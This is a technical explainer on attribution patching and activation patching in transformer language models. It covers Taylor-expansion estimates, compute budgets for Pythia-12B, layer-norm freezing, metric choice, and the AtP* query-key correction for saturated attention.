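# Attribution Patching as a Screen, Activation Patching as the Check: Finding Important Model Components on a Budget

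## How a component's effect is measured exactly and estimated cheaply

Activation patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal computations. A researcher replaces the output of one internal part of the network with the output the same part produced on a different input, then measures how much the network's final answer changes. A large change means the part matters to the behaviour. Each part needs its own run of the network, and a large language model has millions or billions of parts to test. Attribution patching uses calculus to estimate the results of all these experiments from three passes through the network, but some of its estimates are badly wrong. Researchers therefore usually rank the parts with attribution patching, then check the highest-ranked ones with activation patching.

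### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each token position the model keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it. As *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) sets out, the additions come from the layer's attention heads and from its MLP (multilayer perceptron):

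$$r_{\ell}(t) = r_{\ell-1}(t) + \sum_{k} \text{head}_{\ell,k}(t) + \text{MLP}_{\ell}(t)$$

Here $r_{\ell}(t)$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $\ell$, and $k$ indexes the heads in that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

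Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the key as a label for the information a token offers and the value as the content itself. The head compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a final matrix projects the result back into the residual stream. MLPs work within a single position. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, which is a single number.

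From here on, a component is the query, key, value or output of one head, or one MLP neuron, in either case at one token position. A head's output at position 5 and its output at position 9 are therefore separate components.

A forward pass runs the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts from a single number computed from the logits and works back through the model to find gradients, the rates at which that number would change if quantities inside the model changed slightly. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations, the values the model computes on a given input, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the model's weights.

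### The prompt pair, the metric and the true effect

The running example is indirect object identification, a task that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda also uses in *Attribution Patching*. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The contrasting prompt makes Mary the giver, so the right continuation becomes "John". The prompts are deliberately identical otherwise. Much of the model's computation on this sentence, such as recognising English and expecting a name next, doesn't depend on which name appears twice. Those activations are nearly the same on both prompts, so swapping them changes little, and the components that stand out are those that track the repeated name.

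The metric is the single number the researcher computes from the output. Here it can be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", or the log probability of "Mary". Nanda advises against plain probability, because a patch that accounts for half of the logit difference can barely change the probability.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component $n$ as

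$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ the metric and $x^{\text{noise}}$ the contrasting prompt. The "do" term means running the clean prompt, overwriting $n$ with its value from the contrasting prompt, and recomputing everything downstream. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and falls to 1.2 after a researcher overwrites one head's output at the last position. The true effect of that component is −1.8, and rankings use the absolute value, 1.8. With many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the true effects and then take the absolute value, but for the attribution patching estimates they take absolute values before averaging. This makes them less likely to miss a component with positive effects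 on some pairs and negative effects on others.

The "true" effect is specific to this experiment's prompt pair and direction of patching. If a behaviour needs both component A and component B, overwriting either one in the clean run breaks it, so both get large effects. If either is enough alone, the behaviour survives when only one is overwritten, so both look unimportant. Patching in the opposite direction, from the clean prompt into the contrasting run, detects components that are each enough alone but misses those that are needed together. This problem arises in GPT-2 Small, which has "backup" heads that take over on this task when an earlier head fails. Improving the estimate would not fix it, because the estimate approximates the patching result itself.

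### The estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion

Fix the prompt and treat the metric as a function $f$ of one component's activation. Write $a$ for the activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ for its replacement and $\delta = a' - a$ for the change. Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(a') - f(a) = \delta \cdot \nabla f(a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

The left side is the true effect. On the right, $\nabla f(a)$ is the gradient of the metric at the clean activation, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which records how the slope itself changes. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the rest:

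$$\hat{I}(n) = (a' - a) \cdot \nabla f(a)$$

The estimate is the sum of each activation number's change times its slope. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call the true effect minus this estimate the residual. Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the residual consists of the curvature term and the remainder. The estimate is therefore good when the change is small or the metric is nearly linear between $a$ and $a'$.

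In an invented example, a component's activation is two numbers, $(a_1, a_2)$, and the metric is $2a_1 + a_1a_2$. On the clean prompt the activation is (1, 2), so the metric is 4 and its gradient is (4, 1). On the contrasting prompt the activation is (0.8, 2.1), a change of (−0.2, 0.1). The gradient-based estimate of the effect is therefore −0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.70. Substituting the new activation into the metric gives 3.28, so the true effect is −0.72, and the −0.02 that the estimate misses is the curvature term.

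The metric could instead be $4\sigma(a_1 + a_2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If the clean activation is (3, 3) and the replacement is (−1, 1), the clean metric is 3.99, on the upper flat part of the curve, where the slope in each direction is only about 0.0099. The estimated effect is (−4 − 2) × 0.0099, or about −0.06. The patched metric is 2.00, so the true effect is −1.99, about 34 times larger. Adding the curvature term contributes only about −0.18, because the curve's shape at the starting point barely reflects the steep drop farther away.

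The second case also occurs in practice. When only one key changes, the softmax that sets a head's attention weight reduces to a sigmoid. If the head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, the weight is on the flat part of that sigmoid, where its gradient is near zero. Kramár and colleagues found important queries and keys that attribution patching ranked far too low for this reason. They also found that it missed some components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Their modified method, AtP\*, includes a correction for each problem.

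### Why one backward pass is enough

The procedure needs a forward pass on the clean prompt, a forward pass on the contrasting prompt, and a backward pass from the metric on the clean run. The forward passes supply $a$ and $a'$ for every component. The backward pass supplies the gradient for every activation, because it works back from the metric to the first layer, using the chain rule to compute each layer's gradients from those of the layers after it. Each component's estimate then takes only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum.

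These derivatives can share one computation because they are all taken at the same point, the unmodified clean run. In exact patching, each replacement changes the input to the later layers, so each requires recomputing those layers.

Linearity also means that estimates within a layer can be added. The estimate for a head's output across all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position, and the estimate for a layer's whole attention output is the sum over its heads. Estimates for heads in different layers cannot be added this way, because the gradient at an earlier head already includes that head's influence through the later one.

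Nanda compares the two methods on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 25 attention heads, or 1,200 heads in all. On a 100-token prompt, patching every head at every position takes 1,200 × 100 = 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes, roughly 30,000 times less. GPT-2 XL also has 307,200 neurons, and patching each of them at every position of the same prompt would take about 30.7 million forward passes, while attribution patching would still take the equivalent of about four. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron components in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

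Nanda concedes that the 30,000-fold figure is somewhat unfair to activation patching. A sensible researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, which takes 1,200 passes, and then test individual positions only for the heads that mattered. The figure also leaves out checking. If the researcher measures the 100 highest-ranked components exactly, the total rises from 4 passes to 104, nearly all of them for verification. The advantage over the exhaustive sweep then shrinks to a little over 1,100-fold, which is still large.

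### From pruning to screening

Using a derivative in place of an experiment is a much older idea than transformers. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units of a small network they could remove. They wanted to measure the network's error without a unit minus its error with it, but this took a complete pass through the training data for every unit. So they imagined a dial on each unit, set at 1 for normal operation and 0 for removal, and used the derivative of the error with respect to the dial at 1.

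In one of their small experiments, a network had four inputs but needed only the first. The true relevance of that input was 5.36 and the estimate was 0.46. The estimate was more than ten times too small, but it still ranked the right input first by a wide margin. In another network, the ranking depended on the error function. With a linear error, the unit that handled 15 of 16 cases scored 1.49 and the unit for the one exception scored 0.17. With a squared error, they scored 0.029 and 0.033, wrongly ranking the exception unit higher, because the slope of a squared error vanishes as the output approaches its target.

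In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) brought the approach to large image networks. For their exact measure, which they called the oracle, they removed each feature map (one channel of a layer's output) in turn and recorded the change in loss. One network, VGG-16, had 4,224 feature maps. To estimate the effect with less computation, they used the absolute value of activation times gradient. This is the attribution-patching formula with a replacement value of zero, since $a' = 0$ makes the change in activation equal to $-a$.

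Nanda developed the version for prompt pairs at Anthropic in early 2022, and presented it as a way to generate hypotheses rather than confirm them. The post suggested checking the top N estimates with activation patching. Kramár and colleagues turned that suggestion into a procedure. They sort the components by the absolute value of the estimate and patch them one at a time from the top, a step they call verification. To measure the compute this takes, they count the forward passes, including those used for the estimates, until they have patched the K components with the largest true effects.

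The practice has since spread beyond text models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They used attribution patching to find layers that respond to changes in the instruction, then ran activation patching on those layers. The estimates closely tracked the exact effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5, so accurate estimates in one model are weak evidence that estimates will be accurate in another.

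### Why misses matter more than false alarms

Verification corrects overestimates but can miss components whose effects were underestimated. If the sigmoid example is reversed, starting at (−1, 1) and patching in (3, 3), the slope is steep at the start and the estimate is +6.0, against a true effect of +1.99. This component will rank too high, but one forward pass will reveal its real effect. In the original direction, the true effect was just as large but the estimate was −0.06. If a few thousand of the 120,000 components have estimates larger than 0.06 in magnitude and the researcher patches only the top 100, this component will be a false negative, and nothing in the list of verified components will show that it is missing.

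Nanda concludes that false negatives are the errors to worry about, as do Kramár and colleagues, who did not assess how common false positives were, reasoning that verification filters them out. This is mostly right, but false positives still matter when the budget is fixed. If the top 100 components in the ranking were all overestimated, they would use up a budget of 100 measurements, and any important component below them would be missed.

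The asymmetry also limits what a researcher can learn from the verified components. They were chosen for their large estimates, so close agreement between estimate and measurement is evidence about large estimates only. The agreement Wulff and Cangelosi found for GR00T N1.7 has this limit, since they ran the exact tests on layers already selected using the estimates. To find out whether a component with a tiny estimate has a large effect, a researcher would need to measure components left unverified.

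## Deciding what to screen and whether a screen is needed

### A budget for Pythia-12B

Before running anything, a researcher can count the components and work out whether a screen would save more compute than it uses. Kramár and colleagues did much of their testing on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 36 layers, each containing 40 attention heads and 20,480 MLP neurons. One of their prompts, "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", has 15 tokens, including the start-of-sequence token. Each head has a query, a key, a value and an output at every position, which makes 36 × 40 × 4 × 15 = 86,400 attention components. Another prompt names Barcelona as a city and has the model complete the country. It has 7 tokens, which makes 36 × 20,480 × 7 = 5,160,960 neurons, counting each position separately.

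Patching many of these components can't have any effect. In the first pair, the two prompts are identical until the eleventh token, where the contrasting prompt has "Ashley" instead of the second "Michael". Pythia's activations at a position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the first ten positions hold the same values on both prompts, and swapping them changes nothing. That leaves five positions. In the city pair, the first three tokens match, which leaves four.

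The table gives compute in forward passes. The screen takes about 4 passes for the estimates and 1,000 for verification. The corrections in AtP\* would add at most about 74 passes in a 36-layer model.

| Component | Tokens | All positions | Positions that differ | Screen plus 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention components | 15 | 86,400 | 28,800 | 1,004 |
| MLP neurons | 7 | 5,160,960 | 2,949,120 | 1,004 |
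| Attention and MLP layer outputs | 15 | 1,080 | 360 | not needed |
| Residual stream, once per layer | 15 | 540 | 180 | not needed |

Zhang and colleagues patched all 14,336 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2-9B in 53 to 125 seconds on one GPU, depending on the task, or roughly 4 to 9 milliseconds per measurement. If Pythia-12B ran at the same speed, patching its 28,800 attention components would take two to four minutes for one prompt pair, and patching its 2.9 million neurons would take three to seven hours. For 100 prompt pairs, the attention components would take three to seven hours and the neurons two to four weeks.

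For attention components on one short prompt pair, the researcher should usually skip the screen. Exhaustive patching takes only minutes and leaves no component unmeasured, so it won't miss a large effect. The screen becomes worthwhile for neurons, long prompts and large collections of prompt pairs. If $N$ components could have an effect, the estimates take $E$ passes and the researcher verifies $V$ candidates, the screen reduces the number of passes by a factor of $N/(E+V)$. That factor is about 29 for the attention components and 2,900 for the neurons. For the layer outputs it is below one, so the screen would take more passes than measuring everything.

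The coarse-to-fine approach is a middle course that uses only exact measurements, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also recommends it. On Pythia-12B, patching each head's query, key, value and output at all positions together takes 5,760 passes, before any splitting by position. This approach can miss a head that raises the metric at one position and lowers it at another, because the two effects can cancel when all positions are patched together, and the researcher will then never split that head by position.

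### Small components suit the estimate better

Attribution patching is most accurate for small changes, so it works better for small components. Nanda compared its estimates with exact effects in GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys and values, and for most whole layer outputs. They were poor for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Nanda suspects this MLP layer works as an extension of the token embedding, the vector that stands for each word. Words are discrete, so there may be no meaningful straight line from one to another.

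The components that attribution patching estimates least accurately also take the least compute to measure exactly. Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary activation patching for layers and groups of layers. If a long prompt means that even this takes too much compute, they suggest patching fixed blocks of components together, then testing the individual components in the blocks with the largest effects.

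Two details of their set-up are worth copying. First, they patch each neuron after its activation function, the curve that converts its input into its activation. This doesn't change the result of exact patching, but it improves the estimate because there is one less curve between the component and the metric. Second, they include each head's output along with its query, key and value. If a head's query is the same on both prompts, patching the query has no effect, even though the head may matter a great deal.

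Kramár and colleagues report attention components and neurons separately because they expect their effects to differ in size. A researcher screening both should probably keep two lists as well. In a single list of 1,000 candidates, the kind with typically larger effects could fill nearly every place.

### When to freeze layer normalisation

Layer normalisation causes part of the trouble with large components. Before each attention layer, each MLP and the final conversion to logits, the model subtracts the mean from the residual stream vector and divides by the standard deviation. This gives the vector a fixed length, so only its direction matters. Doubling the vector changes nothing downstream, so the gradient along its own direction is zero.

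For a single head or neuron this rarely matters, because its output is a small addition in a space of thousands of dimensions, usually almost at right angles to everything else in the stream. Patching the whole residual stream is different because it replaces one long vector with another of similar length that may point in a completely different direction. Nanda proposed freezing the denominator, which means treating the number the model divides by as a constant during the backward pass.

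Kramár and colleagues analysed this with a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. If the clean vector (1, 0) is replaced with (0, 1), the correct output is (0, 1). The ordinary gradient gives an estimate of (1, 1), because it captures the new direction but not the loss of the old one. Freezing the denominator gives exactly (0, 1).

Freezing does worse than the ordinary estimate when the vector mostly changes length. For example, if the replacement is (0.8, 0.1), which is shorter than the clean vector but points in nearly the same direction, the correct output is about (0.99, 0.12). The ordinary estimate is (1, 0.1), an error of 0.03. The frozen estimate is (0.8, 0.1), an error of 0.19, because it carries the shortening through to the output.

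The general rule follows from their error formulas. Let $r$ be the replacement's length divided by the clean length, and $\theta$ the angle between the two vectors. Then

$$\epsilon_{\text{ordinary}}^2 - \epsilon_{\text{frozen}}^2 = 1 - 2\cos\theta + r(2-r)\cos^2\theta$$

and freezing helps whenever this is positive. If the lengths are equal, the right side becomes $(1-\cos\theta)^2$, so freezing never hurts. If the angle is above 60 degrees, $\cos\theta$ is below one half, and freezing helps for any replacement up to twice the clean length. At smaller angles it can hurt if the lengths differ. Patching one head or neuron barely turns the residual stream, so Kramár and colleagues expect freezing to be unhelpful for nearly all the components they studied.

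They left the idea untested on real models, and a later experiment gives reason to doubt that it would fix residual-stream estimates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small while replacing every layer normalisation with a fixed linear rescaling. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy with its normalisation intact. On 480 indirect-object prompts, they compared estimated and exact effects for the residual stream entering each layer. Removing normalisation didn't reduce the error per layer, which was on average 0.026 larger without it, with a standard deviation across layers of 0.082. It did eliminate a 49% error in direct logit attribution, which estimates what each component adds directly to the logits, so the intervention worked as intended. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinearities probably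 limit attribution patching.

The experiment altered the network, so it doesn't directly test freezing the denominator in an ordinary model. But freezing is a poor reason to trust a residual-stream screen when 180 exact measurements would settle the matter.

### Log probability or logit difference

The choice of metric affects which components count as important and how close to linear the relationship is between a component's output and the metric. The logit difference is linear in the final logits, but the log probability of the right answer flattens as that probability approaches 1, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation.

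Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers and the logit difference is $d$. The log probability of "Mary" is then $-\ln(1+e^{-d})$. Suppose also that replacing one component lowers $d$ from 3.0 to 1.2, and that attribution patching predicts this fall of 1.8 perfectly. The log probability falls by 0.21, but its slope with respect to $d$ is 0.047 at $d = 3.0$, so attribution patching estimates a fall of 0.09. If replacing another component raises $d$ by 1.8, the estimated rise in log probability is 0.09 and the true rise is 0.04. The screen gives both components the same estimated magnitude, although the first component's true effect is about five times as large.

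In an average over many prompts, those on which the model is most confident contribute least, because the slope is about 19 times smaller at $d = 6$ than at $d = 3$.

In practice, the choice of metric seems to matter less than this example suggests. Kramár and colleagues compared three metrics on Pythia-12B and found some evidence that the quality of the ranking isn't sensitive to the metric. They used log probability for their main results. They suspected that logit difference might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is, and noted that logit difference requires choosing a particular wrong answer, which is awkward if several continuations are plausible.

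It is better to choose the metric according to the question the researcher wants to answer. Log probability captures components that raise the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, such as those that recognise that a name comes next, while logit difference does not. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, but warn that it can make damage look like partial recovery. If a model strongly favours the wrong name, a patch that merely scrambles its output will bring the difference closer to zero. Checking the two logits separately exposes this.

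A researcher can use several metrics for verification, since a single patched run supplies the logits for all of them. Screening on a second metric requires another backward pass, which takes only about as much compute as two verifications.

### Noising or denoising

Researchers can patch in either direction. Noising puts activations from the contrasting prompt into the clean run to find components that the behaviour depends on. Denoising puts activations from the clean prompt into the contrasting run to find components that are enough to restore the behaviour.

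Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference between noising and denoising with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. The contrasting prompts are random words. Noising finds both components, because disrupting either one breaks the completion. Denoising finds only the neuron, whose clean activation already includes the head's contribution. It misses the head because restoring the head alone leaves the model without "Peace".

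The two directions also need different gradients, because attribution patching takes the slope in the run that receives the patch. A component may be on a flat part of a curve in the clean run and a steep part in the contrasting run, so the estimate can be good in one direction and poor in the other. On their indirect-object prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* looked notably worse under denoising, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Denoising doesn't always spoil the estimate, since Nanda used it in the GPT-2 Small comparison and found good agreement for heads. But Nanda tested plain attribution patching on a much smaller model, so that result doesn't explain the failure. Anyone screening by denoising should plan to verify more candidates than the published noising results suggest.

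Running the screen in the second direction as well adds only a backward pass, because the two forward passes already supply every activation. This raises the compute needed for estimation from the equivalent of about four forward passes to six.

### Combining many prompt pairs

Results from one prompt pair may reflect quirks of its particular words, so researchers often average over many pairs. The prompts need the same number of tokens and the names in the same places, or "the output of this head at position 11" will mean something different in each. Kramár and colleagues built 120 indirect-object pairs from six names. Averaging multiplies the number of passes needed for verification. Measuring 1,000 candidates on all 120 pairs takes 120,000 passes, while the basic estimates for all the components take about 480.

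Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging the estimates, but not before averaging the true effects, because effects often have opposite signs on different prompts and small errors in the estimates can then wipe out the average. To measure how far the true effects cancel, they define a component's cancellation ratio as

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(n;x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(n;x)|}$$

where $I(n;x)$ is the component's true effect on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if every effect has the same sign and 1 if the positive and negative effects cancel completely. This is separate from the cancellation between paths inside the model, which can occur on a single prompt.

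Suppose a component has true effects of +2.0, −1.5, +1.0 and −0.5 on four pairs. These sum to 1.0 and their absolute values sum to 5.0, so the cancellation ratio is 0.8 and the average effect is 0.25. Suppose attribution patching estimates the effects as +1.5, −1.5, +0.6 and −0.6. Each estimate has the right sign and is off by at most 0.5, but their average is zero, so the component drops to the bottom of the ranking. Averaging their absolute values instead gives 1.05, and the component gets verified.

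Ignoring signs wastes some verification. A component with an effect of +0.25 on all four pairs has the same average importance as the mixed-sign one, but would score only 0.25 even if every estimate were perfect. Components with mixed signs therefore rank above steadier ones that matter just as much on average. This is the right bias for a screen, because verification will reveal the true average of a component that ranks too high. Zhang and colleagues keep the signs when they average, which suits their aim of estimating the average effect accurately.

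Averaging absolute effects can still give a low score to a component that matters on only a few prompts. In the set of 120 pairs, each name is the right answer in 20. If a head responds to just one name, with an effect of 1.2 on those 20 pairs and none on the others, its average is 0.2. It ranks below a head with an effect of 0.25 on every pair. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded to a particular name. Their measure gives such components little weight even when the estimates are perfect, because it defines importance as an average over prompts.

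That is reasonable if the researcher wants the components common to all the prompts. To find specialised components, the researcher could instead rank each one by its largest estimate on any single pair. This requires no further computation, because the estimates for individual pairs already exist. The researcher can then verify each candidate on the pairs where its estimate was large.

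## Correcting the ranking where attention is saturated

Attribution patching ranks some important queries and keys far too low when their head's softmax is on a flat part of its curve. Kramár and colleagues call this problem attention saturation. Their fix, the query-key correction, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps that follow.

### Why the softmax hides large effects

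At a given position, a head scores every token it can attend to. The score of token $j$ is $s_j = q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $q$ is the query, $k_j$ is that token's key and $d$ is the number of entries in each. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, $p_j = e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$. The slope of a weight with respect to its own score is

$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_j} = p_j(1 - p_j)$$

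This slope peaks at 0.25, when the weight is one half, and shrinks towards zero as the weight approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose a head gives a token a weight of 0.999, and replacing the token's key lowers its score by 8. The slope of the weight with respect to the score is 0.000999, so the gradient estimate of the change is about −0.008. A weight of 0.999 means odds of 999 to 1, and lowering the score by 8 divides the odds by $e^8$, or about 2,981. That leaves odds of 0.335 to 1, or a weight of 0.251. The weight actually falls by 0.748, about 94 times the gradient estimate.

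| Clean weight | Change in score | Change the gradient predicts | Actual change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | −8 | −0.008 | −0.748 | 94 times too small |
| 0.999 | −2 | −0.002 | −0.006 | 3 times too small |
| 0.001 | +8 | +0.008 | +0.748 | 94 times too small |
| 0.001 | +4 | +0.004 | +0.051 | 13 times too small |
| 0.5 | +8 | +2.0 | +0.4997 | 4 times too large |

Saturation causes a serious miss only when the replacement moves the score far enough to leave the flat region. If the score falls by only 2 from a weight of 0.999, the estimate is three times too small, but the true change is also tiny. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only once its score has risen by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. For a weight of 0.001 that is 6.9, so a rise of 4 leaves the weight small, while a rise of 8 makes it large.

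The last row of the table shows the opposite error, an overestimate. At the steepest part of the curve, the gradient estimate for the increase in the weight is 2.0, though the weight cannot exceed 1. Recomputing the weights removes this error too, so less of the verification budget goes to false positives.

Values and head outputs come after the softmax in their own head, so they don't need this correction.

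### Correcting the queries

Attribution patching already runs the model on both prompts. During those runs, the researcher stores the queries from the contrasting prompt and the keys and attention weights from the clean prompt. For each head and position, the researcher then combines the replacement query with the clean keys and applies the softmax, which gives the exact weights that patching this query would produce. The corrected estimate multiplies the change in each weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and adds up the results:

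$$\hat{I}^{Q}(n) = \sum_j \left(p'_j - p_j\right) g_j, \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial p_j}$$

Here $p_j$ and $p'_j$ are the clean and patched attention weights on token $j$. The gradient $g_j$ measures how fast the metric would change as $p_j$ increases. It depends on the token's value vector and on the layers after this head, but not on the slope of the head's softmax, so saturation there doesn't shrink it.

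In an invented version of the "Mary" and "John" example, one head at the last position attends only to "Mary", "John" and "store", with almost all its attention on "Mary". Replacing its query lowers the score for "Mary" by 8, raises the score for "John" by 1 and leaves the score for "store" unchanged.

| Token | Clean weight | Patched weight | Change | Gradient on the weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
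| Mary | 0.9990 | 0.142 | −0.857 | 3.0 | −2.57 |
| John | 0.0006 | 0.689 | +0.689 | −1.0 | −0.69 |
| store | 0.0004 | 0.169 | +0.169 | 0 | 0 |

The corrected estimate is −3.26. Plain attribution patching, which also linearises the softmax, gives −0.03. In a ranking of tens of thousands of components, the correction could move the query from a position too low to ever be verified to one that is verified early.

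### Correcting the keys

Keys take more work because each one affects many queries. A query belongs to a single position, but the head compares a key with the queries at its own position and every later one. The corrected estimate for a key therefore sums the effects on all of those queries:

$$\hat{I}^{K}(k_t) = \sum_{q} \sum_j \left(p'_{q,j} - p_{q,j}\right) g_{q,j}$$

Here $p'_{q,j}$ is the weight that query $q$ gives token $j$ after the researcher replaces the key at position $t$. The direct method would replace each of the $T$ keys in turn and recompute up to $T$ weights for each of up to $T$ queries, so the number of operations grows as $T^3$. With 1,024 tokens, that is on the order of a billion operations per head.

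Kramár and colleagues avoid most of this work by using the fact that replacing one key changes only one score in each query's list. For a single query, the odds of the token at position $t$ are

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator contains only the other tokens' scores, which stay the same. Changing the score by $\Delta s_t$ therefore adds exactly $\Delta s_t$ to the logarithm of the odds:

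$$\log\frac{p'_t}{1-p'_t} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \Delta s_t$$

The sigmoid function converts log-odds back into a weight, so one addition and one sigmoid give the new weight on token $t$. The other tokens share whatever attention is left in the same proportions as before, so there is no need to recompute their weights one by one. The effect on the metric through this query simplifies to

$$r_t = c_t\,(g_t - b), \qquad c_t = \frac{p'_t - p_t}{1 - p_t}, \qquad b = \sum_j p_j g_j$$

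The sum $b$ is the same for every key, so the program computes it once per query. Each query-key pair then takes a fixed number of operations, so the total grows as $T^2$. For 1,024 tokens, that is about a million pairs per head.

In the same example, suppose the researcher keeps the clean query and replaces the key for "Mary", lowering its score by 8. Its weight falls from 0.999 to 0.251, so $c_t$ is −0.748 / 0.001 = −748. The average $b$ is 2.9964, so $g_t - b$ is 0.0036. The corrected effect through this query is −748 × 0.0036, or −2.69, compared with a plain estimate of −0.029.

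### Keeping the arithmetic stable

The formula for keys multiplies a very large number by a very small one, and computers store numbers with limited precision. The published algorithm therefore works mostly with logarithms. For each head it first combines all the replacement keys with all the clean queries to get the patched scores. Then, for each query, it takes these steps:

1. Subtract the largest clean score from all the clean scores before taking exponentials, so that none of them overflows. Compute the logarithm of each clean weight, $\ell_t$.
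2. Convert these to log-odds, $d_t = \ell_t - \log(1 - e^{\ell_t})$.
3. For the token with the largest weight, replace that result with a calculation made directly from the scores: its own score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the others.
4. Add the change in score to each token's log-odds and apply the logarithm of the sigmoid, which gives the logarithm of the patched weight, $\ell'_t$.
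5. Compute $c_t$ from $d_t$ and the change $\Delta\ell_t = \ell'_t - \ell_t$.
6. Multiply $c_t$ by $g_t - b$, and add the result to the running total for that key.

Step 3 matters most for the heads that need correcting. If the top score leads its only competitor by 20, its attention weight is about two billionths below 1. 32-bit arithmetic rounds that weight to exactly 1, so step 2 would take the logarithm of zero. Computing the log-odds from the scores gives the correct value, 20. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large models, even a weight of 0.999 rounds to 1.

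Step 5 uses a different formula depending on whether the weight rises or falls:

$$c_t = \begin{cases} e^{\,d_t + \Delta\ell_t + \log(1 - e^{-\Delta\ell_t})} & \text{if the weight rises} \\ -e^{\,d_t + \log(1 - e^{\Delta\ell_t})} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

Both are rearrangements of $e^{d_t}(e^{\Delta\ell_t} - 1)$. They add the exponents before taking the exponential, which prevents overflow when a token goes from almost no attention to a lot. For example, with $d_t = -100$ and $\Delta\ell_t = 99$, $e^{99}$ is too large for a 32-bit float, although $c_t$ is only about 0.37.

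The remaining weak point is the subtraction $g_t - b$. When a token has almost all the attention, $b$ is almost identical to $g_t$. When the top score leads by 20, 32-bit arithmetic can round the difference to zero, which brings back the false negative that the correction was supposed to remove. A slightly different rounding error, multiplied by the huge $c_t$, can instead make the estimate far too large.

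Doing this step in 64-bit arithmetic largely solves the problem. Another solution comes from Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact finite attention responses from RoPE derivatives*, who use an equivalent formula for changes to a single token. They multiply the change in its weight by the difference between its value and the average value of the other tokens, and compute that average without the dominant token. Applied to the metric, this gives

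$$r_t = (p'_t - p_t)\,(g_t - \bar{g}_{-t})$$

where $\bar{g}_{-t}$ is the average gradient over the other tokens, weighted by their attention. In the example, "John" and "store" have an average gradient of −0.6, so the result is −0.748 × 3.6 = −2.69, as before. This version is also easier to interpret: the effect is the amount of attention that moves, times how much more the metric gains from this token than from the tokens that receive the attention instead.

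### The cost and the evidence

Correcting the queries takes about as much compute as the attention calculations in one forward pass, and correcting the keys takes no more. A full forward pass also includes the MLPs, so the two corrections together add less than two forward passes. For one prompt pair, the compute for estimating every component rises from about four passes to less than six. Nearly all the extra compute in AtP\* goes to gradient dropping, which handles effects that cancel.

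Kramár and colleagues tested the correction on Pythia-12B with the prompt that names Barcelona and asks for its country, using Beijing in the contrasting prompt. They patched the attention components to find their true effects, then plotted each component's true rank against its estimated rank. Plain attribution patching gave low ranks to many components with large true effects, especially queries and keys. The query-key correction greatly reduced the number of these errors. Adding gradient dropping helped further, but most of the improvement came from the query-key correction.

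The plots also support saturation as the explanation. Each query and key is coloured by the largest change in any attention weight when the researchers patched it, and many of the false negatives had large changes. Saturation would produce this combination of a small estimate and a large shift in attention. The plots cover only one prompt pair, though, and they don't measure how many verifications the correction saves. The correction also did well on the 120 indirect-object pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it without gradient dropping when screening attention components over many prompts, and using the full AtP\* for a single pair.

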